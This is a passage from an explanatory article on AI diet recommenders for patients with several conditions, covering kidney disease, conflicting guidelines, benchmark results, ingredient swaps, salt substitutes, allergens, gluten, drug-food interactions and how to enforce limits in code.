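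A poor diet plan could also deprive him of a useful medicine. ACE inhibitors can protect the kidneys, but they can also raise potassium. KDIGO says doctors can often manage this by lowering the potassium instead of stopping the drug, and diet is one way to lower it.

Phosphorus works in the same way. Ikizler and colleagues recommend adjusting intake to keep blood phosphate normal, and considering whether the phosphorus comes from animals, plants or additives. The system therefore needs one more laboratory value, which nobody has given it. With that gap, his limits look like this:

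| | Daily limit | One bowl of his soup |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,750–2,100 kcal | About 190 kcal, before any oil |
| Protein | 38.5–56 g | 9–13 g from the lentils |
| Sodium | At most 2,000 mg | About 490 mg |
| Potassium | Restrict, with the amount for a clinician to set | About 700 mg |
| Phosphorus | Unknown until he has a phosphate test | Not yet relevant |

### Why the guidelines collide

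Panels write guidelines for one disease at a time, but many patients have several. Having two or more chronic diseases at once is called multimorbidity. Suppose one guideline sets a minimum L₁ and a maximum U₁ for a nutrient, and another sets L₂ and U₂. A diet can satisfy both only if

max(L₁, L₂) ≤ min(U₁, U₂)

For the man, the public guidelines set a protein minimum of 84 g and the CKD guidelines a maximum of 56 g, so no diet satisfies both. His diet doesn't need to, because the public minimum isn't meant to apply to him without adaptation. Checking whom each guideline covers removes many apparent conflicts.

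It doesn't remove all of them. One of Göz and colleagues' invented patients is a 46-year-old woman with obesity and CKD who is 156 cm tall and weighs 91.5 kg. Both guidelines cover her. The usual equation for the energy a woman uses at rest gives

10 × 91.5 + 6.25 × 156 − 5 × 46 − 161 = 1,499 kcal

Multiplying by 1.375 for light activity gives about 2,060 kcal. The obesity rule subtracts 500 to 750 kcal, which leaves about 1,310 to 1,560. The CKD rule sets a minimum of 25 kcal per kilogram of adjusted weight, which is her ideal weight plus a quarter of the weight above it. Her adjusted weight is 66.7 kg, so the minimum is 1,668 kcal, above the top of the obesity range.

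Her protein targets don't overlap either. The study's obesity rule sets 1.0 to 1.5 g/kg, or 67 to 100 g, to preserve muscle during weight loss, while the CKD rule allows 37 to 53 g. Göz and colleagues prioritise kidney health in both conflicts, with 1,668 to 1,868 kcal, the lower protein range, slower weight loss and monitoring for malnutrition.

Diabetes and CKD guidelines can conflict over specific foods as well as nutrient totals. Diabetes guidelines advise whole grains and legumes, which contain potassium and phosphorus that a kidney patient may have to limit. The conflict is limited, though, because KDIGO also encourages people with CKD to eat whole grains and legumes, with a review of the diet as kidney function falls. Ikizler and colleagues suggest more fruit and vegetables up to stage 4. Kistler and colleagues explain that clinicians used to feel obliged to restrict sodium, potassium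 and phosphorus in every CKD patient, which led patients to eat fewer of these healthy foods.

A program that still contains the old blanket limits would find a conflict in every patient with both diseases and would advise against lentils even for people who benefit from them. The concern about lentils is justified for the man because of his blood potassium.

Gout adds another conflict. A low-carbohydrate diet with a lot of meat may suit someone with diabetes, but meat supplies purines, which the body turns into the uric acid that causes gout. Drug guidelines can also conflict. Göz and colleagues cite a review of 12 national guidelines that found 32 potentially serious interactions between drugs recommended in the diabetes guideline and other diseases, 27 of them with CKD.

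### Testing whether models can resolve the conflicts

Göz and colleagues built 76 short invented patient cases (vignettes) from six conditions: type 2 diabetes, CKD, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. The patient had one condition in 24 cases, two conditions with conflicting diets in 32, two conditions whose diets agree in eight, and three conditions in 12. Many cases included medicines that change the correct advice, and in 12 the patient planned to fast during Ramadan.

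Before they queried any model, the researchers wrote 53 rules that calculated each patient's targets and settled the conflicts. A dietitian approved 49 and corrected four, including the energy range for CKD and the maximum protein in diabetes. They then turned the rules into checklists with 816 items in total:

- 640 must-do items, such as stating a protein target within the patient's range
- 116 must-not items, such as leaving bulgur and bread out of a plan for someone with coeliac disease
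- 60 conflict-resolution items, such as applying the CKD protein limit instead of the obesity target, without advising rapid weight loss

Nine models received every case in Turkish and in English, which produced 1,368 answers in October 2026. Each answer had to include daily targets, a one-day menu, foods to avoid, and interactions with medicines. The prompt named no guideline, so the models had to identify which ones applied.

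Other language models marked the answers. Mistral Medium marked all of them, and three more judges marked all except those from their own developer. If wᵢ is the weight of item i (2 for safety and main targets, 1 for the rest) and sᵢ is its mark (1, ½ or 0), the coverage score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The conflict score is the share of conflict-resolution items that an answer met in full. The judges also listed any advice that could harm the patient, and an answer received a safety flag when most of its judges found something critical. The researchers sorted the flags into clinical hazards, such as ignoring the effect of a drug on potassium, and energy or protein targets outside the range. An answer could have both. These are the results in English:

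| Model | Coverage | Conflicts resolved | Clinical hazard | Target out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 89% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 80% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 75% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 64% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 5% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
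| Cosmos-8B | 39% | 0% | 59.2% | 31.6% |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27% | 0% | 60.5% | 11.8% |

Across both languages, the five proprietary models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) covered 81 to 92% of the checklist and resolved 57 to 89% of the conflicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well as Google's, so openness doesn't explain the difference between the good models and the bad. The models that failed are small or old. Two of the small ones, Cosmos-8B and Trendyol-LLM-7B, still did worst in Turkish, although their developers had adapted them to it. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to keep patient data private would be taking a serious risk with patients like these.

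The coverage score is not much use for finding conflicts that a model got wrong. Average coverage in English was 71% both for patients with one condition and for patients with conflicting pairs. A checklist for a conflicting pair has about 20 points of weight on average, and a critical conflict item is worth 2, so a model that got only the conflict wrong would still score about 90%.

GPT-6 Luna, for example, made such an error in its answer for the 46-year-old woman. It correctly limited her protein to about 50 g but set her energy at about 1,500 kcal, which is within the range for obesity alone and below the minimum for CKD. It resolved one of her two conflicts and missed the other, and two of its three judges flagged the answer as a safety problem.

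### Kidney patients and the average safety figure

The GPT and Claude models had the lowest rates of safety flags in the study, at 5 to 8% of their answers, but these rates are misleading for patients with chronic kidney disease (CKD). Among the six better models, judges flagged about 34% of answers about CKD patients (97 of 288), compared with about 6% of answers about everyone else. CKD patients made up only 24 of the 76 cases but accounted for 97 of these models' 135 flagged answers.

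Göz and colleagues don't give this split for each model. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each had only four to six flagged answers per language. If the share from CKD cases was the same as for the whole group, these models' rate of flagged answers for CKD patients would be roughly 12 to 18%. That is well below a third, but still too high for a patient to follow the advice unchecked.

Some of the flags concern risks that are slow to develop or debatable. A woman who eats 1,500 kcal instead of 1,668 won't come to immediate harm, though eating too little for years could lead to malnutrition. Some clinicians might accept the lower figure if she were losing weight under supervision.

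The judges agreed poorly about harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.79 for the checklist items but only 0.33 for the safety flag. The judges were unanimous in 45% of cases about whether an answer contained critical harm. The 5 to 8% figure is therefore fairly uncertain, though the gap between the best and worst models is much too large for disagreement among judges to explain.

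The dietitian also marked 24 answers without seeing the model's name or the judges' verdicts, and she agreed with the panel on 90% of 300 items. The panel had flagged all eight answers she found harmful, plus one whose problem she considered minor. This is reassuring, but eight cases are too few to show that the panel rarely misses harm. She had also approved the rules beforehand, so her agreement shows that the judges apply her checklist much as she does, but not whether another dietitian would have written the same one.

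The cases were also more complete than real ones, since each gave a full list of diagnoses, medicines and laboratory values, whereas the man typed a request for a less salty soup. Some were also inconsistent, because the researchers drew laboratory values independently of one another. In 11 of the 24 CKD cases, the kidney function calculated from the patient's blood creatinine differed from the stated eGFR by more than 10 points, which a careful doctor would have queried.

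The results probably understate what models can now do, because the researchers ran those with adjustable reasoning at the "low" setting, and stronger models are now available. But no patient ate any of these meals. Zhang and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence, from technical performance up to outcomes that matter to patients, such as quality of life and death, and this study belongs at the first. It is still the most useful test of this problem because it marks each conflict separately. In an earlier case that Göz and colleagues cite, three of ten chatbots told the same patient to eat both less and more protein.

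### Who should choose where the guidelines don't

Göz and colleagues had to make choices that no guideline settles, such as what energy range to set for an older kidney patient. They left these to their dietitian, who changed four rules, so the answers were not obvious. Every diet recommender for patients involves choices like these. If the developer doesn't make them openly, they are left to a language model again in each conversation, and even the best model in the study got some wrong.

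For common combinations, a dietitian and a doctor can settle each conflict in advance and record it like any other guideline fact. This is manageable for six conditions, which form 15 pairs and 20 triples, but nobody will approve all 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that 20 conditions form. Some systems give each limit a priority score and apply the limit with the higher score. This covers every combination, but the scores also build in somebody's judgement in a form that is harder to question. A better policy is to set targets only for approved combinations.

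The approved choices can also go out of date. KDIGO is already updating the chapter of its 2024 guideline that contains the protein, sodium and potassium advice. New evidence on drugs prompted the update, so the diet figures may not change.

Other choices belong to the patient and whoever treats him. KDIGO advises taking quality of life and other diseases into account when managing high potassium, and Ikizler and colleagues recommend that a dietitian work with a physician on the diet. According to Göz and colleagues, the Turkish Dietetic Association treats AI output as a draft and leaves the final judgement to the dietitian. If the man would rather keep his lentil soup and give up orange juice and potatoes, no guideline makes that choice wrong, and a clinician can set a potassium target that allows the soup.

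The developer can fix this patient's sodium limit at 2,000 mg, which satisfies both kidney panels, and use 56 g of protein as a default until a dietitian chooses otherwise. His doctor or dietitian has to set the potassium target after a repeat blood test. Until then, the software can help him make the soup less salty, but it has no basis for telling him he can eat a bowl every day.

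## Ingredient swaps and foods a patient must not be given

The simplest way to make the man's soup less salty is to use less salt. But people who ask for a lower-salt recipe usually want it to taste the same, so a recommender often looks for a replacement instead. This ingredient substitution carries a risk that using less salt doesn't, because it adds a food the person was not eating before.

*A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (Kim, Venkataramanan and Sheth, 2025) distinguishes swaps required by a health problem from those made by choice, such as for veganism, or for practical reasons, such as a missing ingredient. The same software usually handles all of them. A poor substitute for butter may only spoil a cake for someone who has run out, but someone with a milk allergy may need emergency care if the substitute contains milk.

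### How software finds a substitute

The oldest approach counts which ingredients appear together in recipes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recipes contain lentils and 300 contain cumin. If the two were unrelated, about 30 recipes would contain both. If 60 do, the pair is twice as common as chance predicts, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 1:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

A high score means that two ingredients go well together, not that one can replace the other. To find substitutes, programs look for pairs that appear with the same other ingredients but rarely in the same recipe, such as butter and margarine.

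Embedding methods learn a list of numbers for each ingredient from the recipes it appears in, and compare ingredients with the same similarity formula that retrieval systems use for passages. Knowledge graphs can store substitutions as links, alongside links for nutrients and food families. Language models generate a swap from patterns in their training text, without an explicit comparison, which lets them take the dish into account. The best swap can depend on the dish. Kim and colleagues point out that eggs bind a cake but are the main food in scrambled eggs, where tofu may work better than a binding agent.

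Most of the evidence about which ingredient swaps work comes from home cooks. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (2025) uses a collection of 70,520 substitutions for 44,000 recipes, and treats substitution as a matter of taste that a program can learn from a few examples given by the user. This is a sensible way to learn whether someone likes tofu, but not which swaps are safe for a patient, since few of the cooks had the patient's disease or knew about it.

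Similarity can make a substitute more dangerous, because ingredients that behave alike in a dish often have nearly the same composition. Spelt flour makes good bread because spelt is a kind of wheat, so it contains the gluten that people with coeliac disease must avoid. Goat's milk resembles cow's milk so closely that most people with a cow's milk allergy react to both. Potassium chloride tastes salty but can be dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the man in the bromide case was poisoned by sodium bromide, which is chemically similar to table salt.

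A health score alone doesn't prevent unsafe swaps. *Translating Dietary Standards into Healthy Meals with Minimal Substitutions* (2026) reports that one to three swaps can make a meal 10% healthier and 32% cheaper, where "healthier" means closer to the daily intakes recommended for the general public. Such a score would rate a swap that adds potassium to a low-potassium meal as an improvement, even for a patient who must limit potassium.

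### Five checks for a swap

A recommender should therefore treat similarity as a source of candidates and test each one before showing it to the user:

1. Edible: the substitute is a food, sold for eating. Requiring a match in a food composition database would have stopped sodium bromide.
2. Allergens: neither the ingredient nor the particular product contains anything the person must avoid.
3. Nutrient limits: the whole dish, with the new ingredient in the right quantity, stays within every limit, including those for nutrients that the user did not mention.
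4. Medicines: the change doesn't alter the effect of a drug or add to its side effects.
5. The dish: the substitute does the job that the original did, and the person will eat the result.

The order of the checks does not change which candidates pass, but this order puts first the checks that a program can make without knowing the amounts, and leaves taste until last. A program that ranks by taste and then checks only the top candidate may reject it and miss a safe swap further down the list. If every candidate fails, the program should report that there is no suitable swap, which is another case of abstention.

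Language models can do surprisingly poorly on the third check. *UMAMI* tests it with 1,220 decisions, each with a picture of a food, possible nutrient records for it and eight candidate replacements. A valid replacement must cut a target nutrient by at least 20%, raise no other limited nutrient by more than 25%, and stay within the person's own limits. The correct answer is the one candidate that meets all these conditions, or "none" if no candidate does.

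Answers were 96.7% correct when an image-matching program identified the food and ordinary code applied the rule. Given the same matches and records, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 92.8% right when it reasoned at length before answering and 18.0% when it did not. Llama-3.1-8B did badly even when it reasoned step by step. Of the 1,032 replacements it picked, 909 cut the target nutrient enough, but only 419 kept the other nutrients within bounds. It answered "none" in only 86 of the 440 cases with no valid replacement.

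The comparison favours code because the researchers used the same rule to set the correct answers, so code could fail only by identifying the wrong food. Both models are small, and larger ones would do better. Still, Llama's errors are the ones to worry about in a patient, because it usually corrected the nutrient named in the request but overlooked the others, and it rarely reported that nothing fitted. The test provides little evidence about kidney patients in particular, since personal limits changed the correct answer in only 2.2% of cases.

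### Salt and potassium chloride

Salt substitutes usually replace part of the sodium chloride with potassium chloride. A common mix is 75% sodium chloride and 25% potassium chloride by weight. Sodium makes up 39.3% of sodium chloride, and potassium makes up 52.4% of potassium chloride. If the man replaces the 5 g of salt in his pot with 5 g of this mix, the amounts are:

- sodium before: 5 g × 39.3% ≈ 1,970 mg
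- sodium after: 3.75 g × 39.3% ≈ 1,475 mg
- potassium added: 1.25 g × 52.4% ≈ 655 mg

The pot makes four bowls, and each already contains about 700 mg of potassium from the lentils and tomatoes.

| What goes into the pot | Sodium per bowl | Potassium per bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g of table salt | 490 mg | 700 mg |
| 5 g of the 75/25 mix | 370 mg | 865 mg |
| 5 g of pure potassium chloride | Almost none | 1,355 mg |
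| 2.5 g of table salt | 245 mg | 700 mg |

Shops sell both a mix of sodium chloride and potassium chloride and nearly pure potassium chloride as salt substitutes, so a program's recommendation to use "a salt substitute" could mean either. Halving the salt removes twice as much sodium as replacing it with the mix, and adds no potassium.

There is a strong case for potassium-enriched salt for most people with high blood pressure, because they will use it. *Potassium-Enriched Salt Substitutes* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cites a large trial in which 92% of participants were still using it after five years. It also cites a combined analysis of 21 trials with 31,949 people, in which salt substitutes lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by an average of 4.6 mmHg and reduced major heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 11%.

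*Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes*, which the World Health Organization (WHO) issued on 27 January 2025, recommends that adults who choose to use table salt replace it with a lower-sodium substitute that contains potassium. The recommendation is conditional, meaning that WHO is less certain that the benefits outweigh the harms everywhere. One reason is that in some places many people have undiagnosed kidney disease.

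The recommendation excludes children, pregnant women, and anyone with impaired kidneys or another condition that reduces the removal of potassium. It covers only the salt that people add themselves, not the salt in soy sauce, packaged food or restaurant meals. WHO also warns against using the substitute in meals shared with a household member who is at risk of high blood potassium. Recipe software could easily miss this warning. For example, the man's healthy wife could ask for a lower-salt lentil soup, be advised to use the substitute because it is suitable for her, and then serve the soup to him.

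WHO's evidence comes from 26 trials with almost 35,000 adults, in which the substitutes raised blood potassium by an average of 0.12 mmol/L. All of these trials excluded people for whom extra potassium could be harmful, so the average can't be used to predict what would happen to this man.

In *Salt substitutes and misrepresentation of WHO recommendations*, a letter to *The Lancet Public Health*, Cappuccio (2025) objects to people describing the guideline as a call to switch salts. Cappuccio, one of its expert reviewers, points out that WHO strongly recommends eating less sodium and suggests the substitute only for whatever table salt people still want. He also argues that sodium intake hardly changed in the main trials, so the benefits probably came from the added potassium, which is also the ingredient that endangers this man.

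*Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* is a summary for policymakers from the George Institute, a research institute that campaigns for switching to these substitutes. It gives the recommendation without its exclusions, and the risk in kidney disease appears on the next page under a different heading. A retrieval system that splits documents at headings could easily return the recommendation without the warning.

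Official guidelines also disagree about potassium-enriched salt. Xu and colleagues searched 32 guidelines on high blood pressure and 14 on kidney disease. Only four of the blood-pressure guidelines mention it. The European and Chinese ones recommend it (the Chinese only for people with good kidney function), the Taiwanese one describes a trial, and the British one only lists people who should avoid it. Four of the kidney guidelines mention it. Three warn against it, and one, from China, allows careful use by patients not yet on dialysis.

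Whether the man should be given the mix depends on the guideline. Under the British guideline, his age, his kidney disease and his ACE inhibitor would each rule it out. KDIGO's 2021 blood-pressure guideline advises caution in "advanced" kidney disease, which Xu and colleagues take to mean stages 4 and 5. He is in stage 3b, so on their reading the caution doesn't apply to him. They propose that doctors recommend the mix to everyone with high blood pressure except people with advanced kidney disease, those on potassium supplements or potassium-sparing diuretics, and those with another contraindication. They argue against excluding everyone who takes an ACE inhibitor.

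That argument is reasonable for populations, since broad exclusions deprive many people of a cheap treatment, and lasting rises in potassium were uncommon in the one trial that did not screen out people at risk. But a program that applied the proposed wording literally could offer him the mix, unless the developer had listed a blood potassium of 5.1 as a contraindication. He loses almost nothing under the cautious reading because using less salt works better anyway.

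A rule based on percentages could also let the mix through. It meets *UMAMI*'s standard for sodium, with a 25% cut, and it raises the potassium in a bowl from 700 to 865 mg, a 23% increase that is under the 25% ceiling. With the lower lentil figure from the food table, a bowl starts at 580 mg and the same addition raises potassium by 28%, so the swap fails. His safety would therefore depend on which lentil record the program picked. The percentage also understates the change in his body, because he absorbs added potassium salts more fully than the potassium in plants. At KDIGO's rough absorption rates, the potassium he absorbs from a bowl would rise by 35 to 42%.

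For this patient, the developer needs a strict rule that excludes added potassium salts unless a clinician has approved them. The rule must also cover reduced-sodium stock cubes and canned soups.

### Allergens in ingredients and products

An allergen check can fail when a food's name doesn't mention the allergen. A macaron contains almond flour, pesto often contains nuts, and Worcestershire sauce usually contains fish. A filter that searches ingredient names for "nut" allows almond milk but rejects nutmeg and butternut squash. According to *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, Niszczota and Rybicka found that ChatGPT usually left allergens out of elimination diets, but included almond milk in a nut-free one. They tested 56 diets from a version that is now long out of date.

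Newer models rarely mistake almonds for a harmless ingredient, but they still need the user's allergy in the prompt. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests assistants that store facts about a user and retrieve them later. In one example, a user with a known tree-nut allergy asks about macarons. When the allergy was in the prompt, GPT-5-mini warned that macarons contain almond flour and suggested nut-free alternatives. An assistant that had to retrieve the allergy from memory handled a direct question correctly but failed to apply the allergy when the question was indirect, probably because a question about macarons doesn't resemble a note about tree nuts. Diet recommenders should therefore include the user's allergies in every request instead of relying on a search to find them.

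A model can also obey an allergy rule and still be unhelpful. In a case from *CL-bench* (2026), a recipe assistant was told never to include peanuts or dairy, and a user asked for an oxtail "mac and cheese". GPT-5.2 left out dairy but did not produce a workable dairy-free recipe. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) describes a related trade-off in much smaller models, where training improved allergen safety but made the recipes less coherent. A user who gets an unusable recipe may make the original dish instead.

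Someone who reacts to one substance may also react to a closely related one. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, a November 2026 study of skin allergies, found that GPT-4 recommended some products with cross-reactive ingredients. It advised patients to check suggestions against allergen databases and current labels. The same advice applies to food, because ingredient lists in databases go out of date.

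Food labels also leave out some allergen information. US law requires labels on packaged food to list nine major allergens, and EU law requires 14. Warnings such as "may contain nuts" are voluntary in both places, so a product without one may still contain traces of nuts. Software should report "no allergen found on the label" rather than call a food allergen-free, and tell users to read the label on the packet they buy.

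### Gluten

Coeliac disease is a good test of ingredient swaps because the correct replacement can still contain gluten. *Dietary Therapies for Gastrointestinal Disorders*, a June 2026 review, recommends legumes, buckwheat and whole grains labelled gluten-free, partly because processed gluten-free products tend to be low in fibre. Buckwheat is not a kind of wheat and is naturally gluten-free, so a check against a knowledge graph will pass it.

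Yalçimin Öcal and Gökmen Özel (2025), in *Naturally gluten-free flours are commonly contaminated*, bought 163 oat, buckwheat, corn and rice flours in Turkey and measured their gluten. The legal limit for a gluten-free label is 20 parts per million (ppm), which is 20 mg per kilogram. These are the shares above it:

| Flour | Labelled gluten-free | Packaged, no gluten-free label | Sold loose |
|---|---|---|---|
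| Oat | 6 of 13 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Buckwheat | 2 of 16 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Corn | 1 of 10 | 1 of 15 | 9 of 13 |
| Rice | 0 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 13 |

Loose flour contained a median of 67 ppm of gluten when the shop used a shared spoon, against 8 ppm when it didn't. At 67 ppm, 150 g of flour contains about 10 mg of gluten, which the researchers give as the lowest daily amount known to harm the gut. Some samples may have contained much more, since the researchers recorded every reading above 80 ppm as 80. The shops were in Turkey, and a Canadian study of similar products found contamination much less often. Still, a recommender that suggests buckwheat flour should specify flour labelled gluten-free.

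Other sources of gluten are harder to spot. *Availability and Purchasing of Gluten-Free Cereal Products* lists sauces, canned soups, broth and beer. If the man had coeliac disease, a stock cube containing wheat or barley might make his soup unsafe, though the lentils would seem the more obvious ingredient to check. US allergen rules cover wheat but not barley or rye, so a program that reads only the allergen statement on a US label will miss barley malt.

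Restaurant dishes described as gluten-free can also contain gluten. *Rethinking Celiac Disease Management* cites a study that detected it in about 32% of such dishes, and a trial in which 50 mg of gluten a day, roughly a breadcrumb's worth, damaged the gut in nearly half of the patients.

Still, a blanket ban burdens people who already find it hard to eat out. *Shared Fryers May Not Always Be as Risky for Gluten Cross-Contact*, from October 2026, points out that there is little evidence for the standard advice to avoid every fryer also used for battered food. A recommender should probably keep the cautious advice until guidelines change, but it should label the rule as precautionary so that someone can revise it later.

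### Foods that clash with medicines

Drug and food interactions need several kinds of rule, and a simple list of forbidden foods covers only some of them:

| Medicine | Food or nutrient | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, which prevents blood clots | Vitamin K, abundant in leafy greens, weakens it | Keep intake steady |
| Potassium-sparing diuretics | Potassium builds up in the blood | Limit the total, and avoid potassium salts |
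| ACE inhibitors | The same, usually to a lesser degree | Depends on kidneys and blood potassium |
| Some statins, which lower cholesterol | Grapefruit raises the amount of drug in the blood | Avoid grapefruit |

Warfarin complicates ingredient swaps because doctors set the dose to suit what the patient normally eats. Suddenly adding a daily spinach salad risks a clot, and suddenly giving up spinach risks bleeding. A program therefore can't judge a swap without knowing the patient's usual diet, and banning spinach for everyone on warfarin would be wrong for those who eat it every day.

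Apparently healthy food can also conflict with a patient's disease. In *Med-Diet*, GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is rich in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid, and Llama-3.3-70B suggested seafood to patients with gout.

### NutriOrion

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NutriOrion*, built a system for patients with several diseases that tries to handle medicines explicitly. It divides the work among ten agents, each of which is a language model with its own role and instructions. The paper dates from February 2026, and the agents run on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. A plan takes shape like this:

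1. Four agents separately assess the patient's body measurements, clinical results, medicines and diet. They can't see one another's work, so an early mistake by one doesn't influence the rest. The system supplies passages from guidelines for them to work from.
2. The agent for medicines looks up each drug in DailyMed, a US government collection of drug labels, and extracts the warnings about food.
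3. Specialist dietitian agents adjust the diet advice for each diagnosis. High blood pressure, for example, brings in the sodium limits of DASH, a diet designed to lower blood pressure.
4. Another agent scores the patient's health problems and ranks them.
5. The system puts the drug warnings into the prompt of a final agent, which writes the plan. Every entry has an action (Continue, Replace or Add), a food and a reason.
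6. Ordinary code converts the plan into a standard format for hospital records.

The score in step 4 is a weighted sum, in which each factor runs from 0 to 1:

S = w₁ × severity + w₂ × urgency + w₃ × modifiability

Modifiability is how far a change in diet can improve the problem. It is meant to settle conflicts, such as when DASH calls for plenty of potassium but kidney disease calls for less. Suppose, with invented values and weights of one third each, that the man's raised potassium scores 0.6 for severity, 0.5 for urgency and 0.6 for modifiability, while his blood pressure scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The totals are 0.57 and 0.60, so blood pressure comes first, but the diet for blood pressure would raise his potassium further. This happens because a sum lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. That is fine for deciding what to discuss first with a patient, but a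 danger should not be outweighed because another problem responds better to diet.

The Continue, Replace and Add format is the best idea in the design because it starts from what the patient already eats and puts each food in a separate field that a program can read.

### What the 12.1% figure hides

Wu and colleagues ran the system on the records of 330 stroke survivors from a US national health survey, none of whom received the plans. The check for drug and food conflicts covered 157 patients who took warfarin, a potassium-sparing diuretic or a statin. Of the 132 plans that named specific foods, 16 (12.1%) included one that conflicted with the patient's medicine.

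| System | Recommendations that name a specific food | Conflicts, warfarin | Conflicts, potassium-sparing diuretic | Conflicts, statin | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutriOrion | 97.8% | 9 of 26 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 94 | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 6 of 28 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 114 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2% | 13 of 28 | 11 of 15 | 2 of 114 | 16.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 20.8% | 5 of 23 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 93 | 4.8% |

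Most of the patients took statins, and hardly any plan contained a food that conflicts with statins. Among the other patients, who took warfarin or a potassium-sparing diuretic, NutriOrion gave a conflicting food to 16 of 38 (42%). The groups are small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a system with a rate near 40% isn't safe for these patients.

Wu and colleagues call the common cause of these failures the "Healthy Food Trap". The models recommended leafy greens, bananas, avocados and tomatoes, which are good for most stroke survivors, to patients whose medicines make these foods a problem. The paper lists a 27% average rise in potassium among NutriOrion's improvements to patients' diets, but a rise in potassium is the hazard for patients on potassium-sparing diuretics.

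The systems with the best safety scores mostly gave vague advice. Llama-3-70B had no conflicts in 97 plans, but only 18.1% of its recommendations named a specific food. A version of NutriOrion without its fixed workflow had no conflicts in 157 plans, and 24.2% of its recommendations were specific. "Eat more healthy foods" can't conflict with warfarin, but the patient still has to choose the vegetables and could pick one that does. Wu and colleagues are right to report the two measures together, and a buyer should distrust any safety figure reported without a measure of how specific the advice was.

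### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

Wu and colleagues describe their plans as valid "by construction", and their formula requires the similarity between the plan and every forbidden item to stay below a threshold. The procedure they set out does not enforce this requirement. The system only places the warnings in the final agent's prompt and asks for a plan that respects them, and no step tests the finished plan and rejects it if it conflicts. A model usually follows such instructions but not always, so the 16 conflicting plans are to be expected.

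The NutriOrion team blames the wording of drug labels. A label may warn about foods rich in vitamin K without listing spinach or kale, and the team argues that rule-based filters can't make that connection. A search for words on the label would miss these foods, but a food composition database lists the vitamin K in spinach. To evaluate the plans, the team had already matched the recommended foods to FNDDS, which has figures for both vitamin K and potassium. They could have run the same match before the patient's plan was final. Calculating a day's total would have required precise portion sizes, which NutriOrion doesn't give yet, but even the amount per typical serving would have flagged kale.

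Their other objection to filtering afterwards is that deleting foods can leave an incoherent plan, which is true if the program does nothing else. A better program sends the plan back with the reason for the rejection, requests another food, and checks again. After a few failures, it tells the user that it has no suitable swap.

Filtering recipes in code can also miss violations. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification*, built a recipe finder called CARE. A small language model turns a request into a list of limits and forbidden ingredients, the program searches 400,000 recipes, and a rule engine discards every recipe that breaks a listed limit. The recipes met the user's constraints only 85.0% of the time, but this rose to 98.5% when a second language-model step checked the ingredient lists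 and cooking instructions for hidden violations.

The hard filter can fail 15% of the time because it enforces only the limits on its list, using the data it has. If the language model overlooks a limit in the request, or a recipe contains an ingredient that the filter doesn't recognise as forbidden, the recipe passes. CARE's nutrient data cover only calories, protein, fat, carbohydrate and fibre, so it could not apply a sodium or potassium limit to the man's soup however well its code worked.

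A recommender for patients needs both methods, because a language model is good at noticing that pesto may contain nuts or that a recipe's last line adds soy sauce, while code is good at applying the same limit to every plan. The limits should come from the patient's record and the approved guideline facts, so that they don't depend on a model reading the request correctly. The check also can't rely on the model's own nutrient estimates. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* tested four chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and all of them tended to underestimate the potassium and phosphorus in their meal plans.

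The program must also control the final text the user reads. If code approves a recipe and a language model then writes an introduction, the model can add "or try a pinch of low-sodium salt" after the check. It is safest to let the model write only about approved items and to scan its text for any other food before sending it.

For the man's request, such a program would reject the 75/25 mix because it contains potassium chloride, and would reject a reduced-sodium stock cube if its label lists the same ingredient. It would accept halving the salt and adding lemon juice and cumin. Two tablespoons of juice and two teaspoons of cumin add only about 25 mg of potassium to each bowl, and the sodium falls from 490 to about 245 mg. Replacing the salt does not reduce the 700 mg of potassium from the lentils and tomatoes.

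## Explaining a recommendation, and testing whether the explanation is true

The man with the soup may ask why the program suggested half the salt with lemon juice and cumin instead of a salt substitute. His dietitian may ask too, as may anyone who investigates if something goes wrong, but they need different answers.

| Reader | Question | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Should I follow this? | One reason in plain words, and a warning about salt substitutes |
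| His dietitian | Is this right for him? | The patient facts that the program used, the guideline behind each limit, and the sodium and potassium in a bowl |
| An auditor | Where did the error come from? | A log of the food records and their versions, the rules that ran, the options they rejected, and any text that a model wrote |

One explanation rarely serves all three. The full log would overwhelm the man with database record numbers, and an auditor couldn't tell from a friendly sentence about potassium that the program looked up boiled lentils instead of dried ones.

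*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes explanations written for users from explanations of how a model reached its decision. An explanation of the decision has to be faithful, meaning it identifies what actually produced the recommendation. A reason written for a user can be true, relevant and easy to follow without being faithful.

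### Contextual, contrastive and counterfactual explanations

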